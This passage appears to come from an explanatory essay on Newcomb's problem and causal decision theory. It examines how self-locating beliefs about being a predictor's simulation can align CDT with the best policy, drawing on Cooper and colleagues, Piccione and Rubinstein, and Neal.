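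The two views can disagree when the predictor is weaker. A predictor of accuracy R simulates the agent with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise guesses at random. For a thirder, the causal advantage of one-boxing in the running example is

[10(2R − 1) − 1]/(2R).

This is positive when R is above 0.55, the same threshold as for EDT. For a halfer, the threshold is about 0.59. At an accuracy of 0.57, one-boxing averages $5.70 and two-boxing $5.30, but a CDT agent that reasoned as a halfer would still two-box.

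Thirding works because it makes the agent give each possible position a probability in proportion to how often it expects to be there. A CDT agent then prefers one act to another exactly when shifting its policy slightly toward that act would raise the average payoff. At the best policy, no such shift can raise the payoff, so the agent has no reason to depart from it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved this in 1997 for problems involving only exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend it to cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways.

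Some of these cases are equivalent to running simulations. In one of their examples, another player cooperates with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³,

where p is the agent's own probability of cooperating. A player that ran three simulations of the agent and copied the majority five times out of six would behave in exactly this way. Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence exactly when it is a polynomial of a suitable form. A square root does not qualify, but enough simulations can approximate any continuous dependence as closely as one likes, and the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original. If the dependence is also smooth, the agent can use beliefs that match it near the policy it is considering.

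The method can fail if the dependence has a jump. Cooper and colleagues show that in some such problems, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT compatible with the best policy. A predictor that fills the box whenever p is at least ½ has such a jump, so their guarantee does not cover it.

A noiseless policy-reader fills the box exactly as often as a predictor that simulates the agent once. An agent that thinks it may be that simulation therefore has a causal reason to one-box, which Bell and colleagues' learners lack. This belief lets the agent account for the effect of its policy on the forecast. Basu and colleagues' learner also accounts for that effect, but without supposing that it might be a simulation.

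It is less clear that the agent should believe it might be a simulation when the predictor doesn't run one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that it perhaps should, if all that matters is that the forecast behaves as the agent does. A participant who applied this to Neal's predictor with an accuracy of 0.770 would assign a probability of about 35% to being a simulation, and CDT would then recommend one-boxing. Neal recommends two-boxing in this case because the forecast comes from records of other people. The case of the coin-tossers supports him, because the category predictor, unlike a simulation, does not respond to their policy.

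Cooper and colleagues also define the best policy by EDT's standard, under which adopting a policy counts as evidence about the prediction. If a predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent that can commit only later would still commit to two-boxing.
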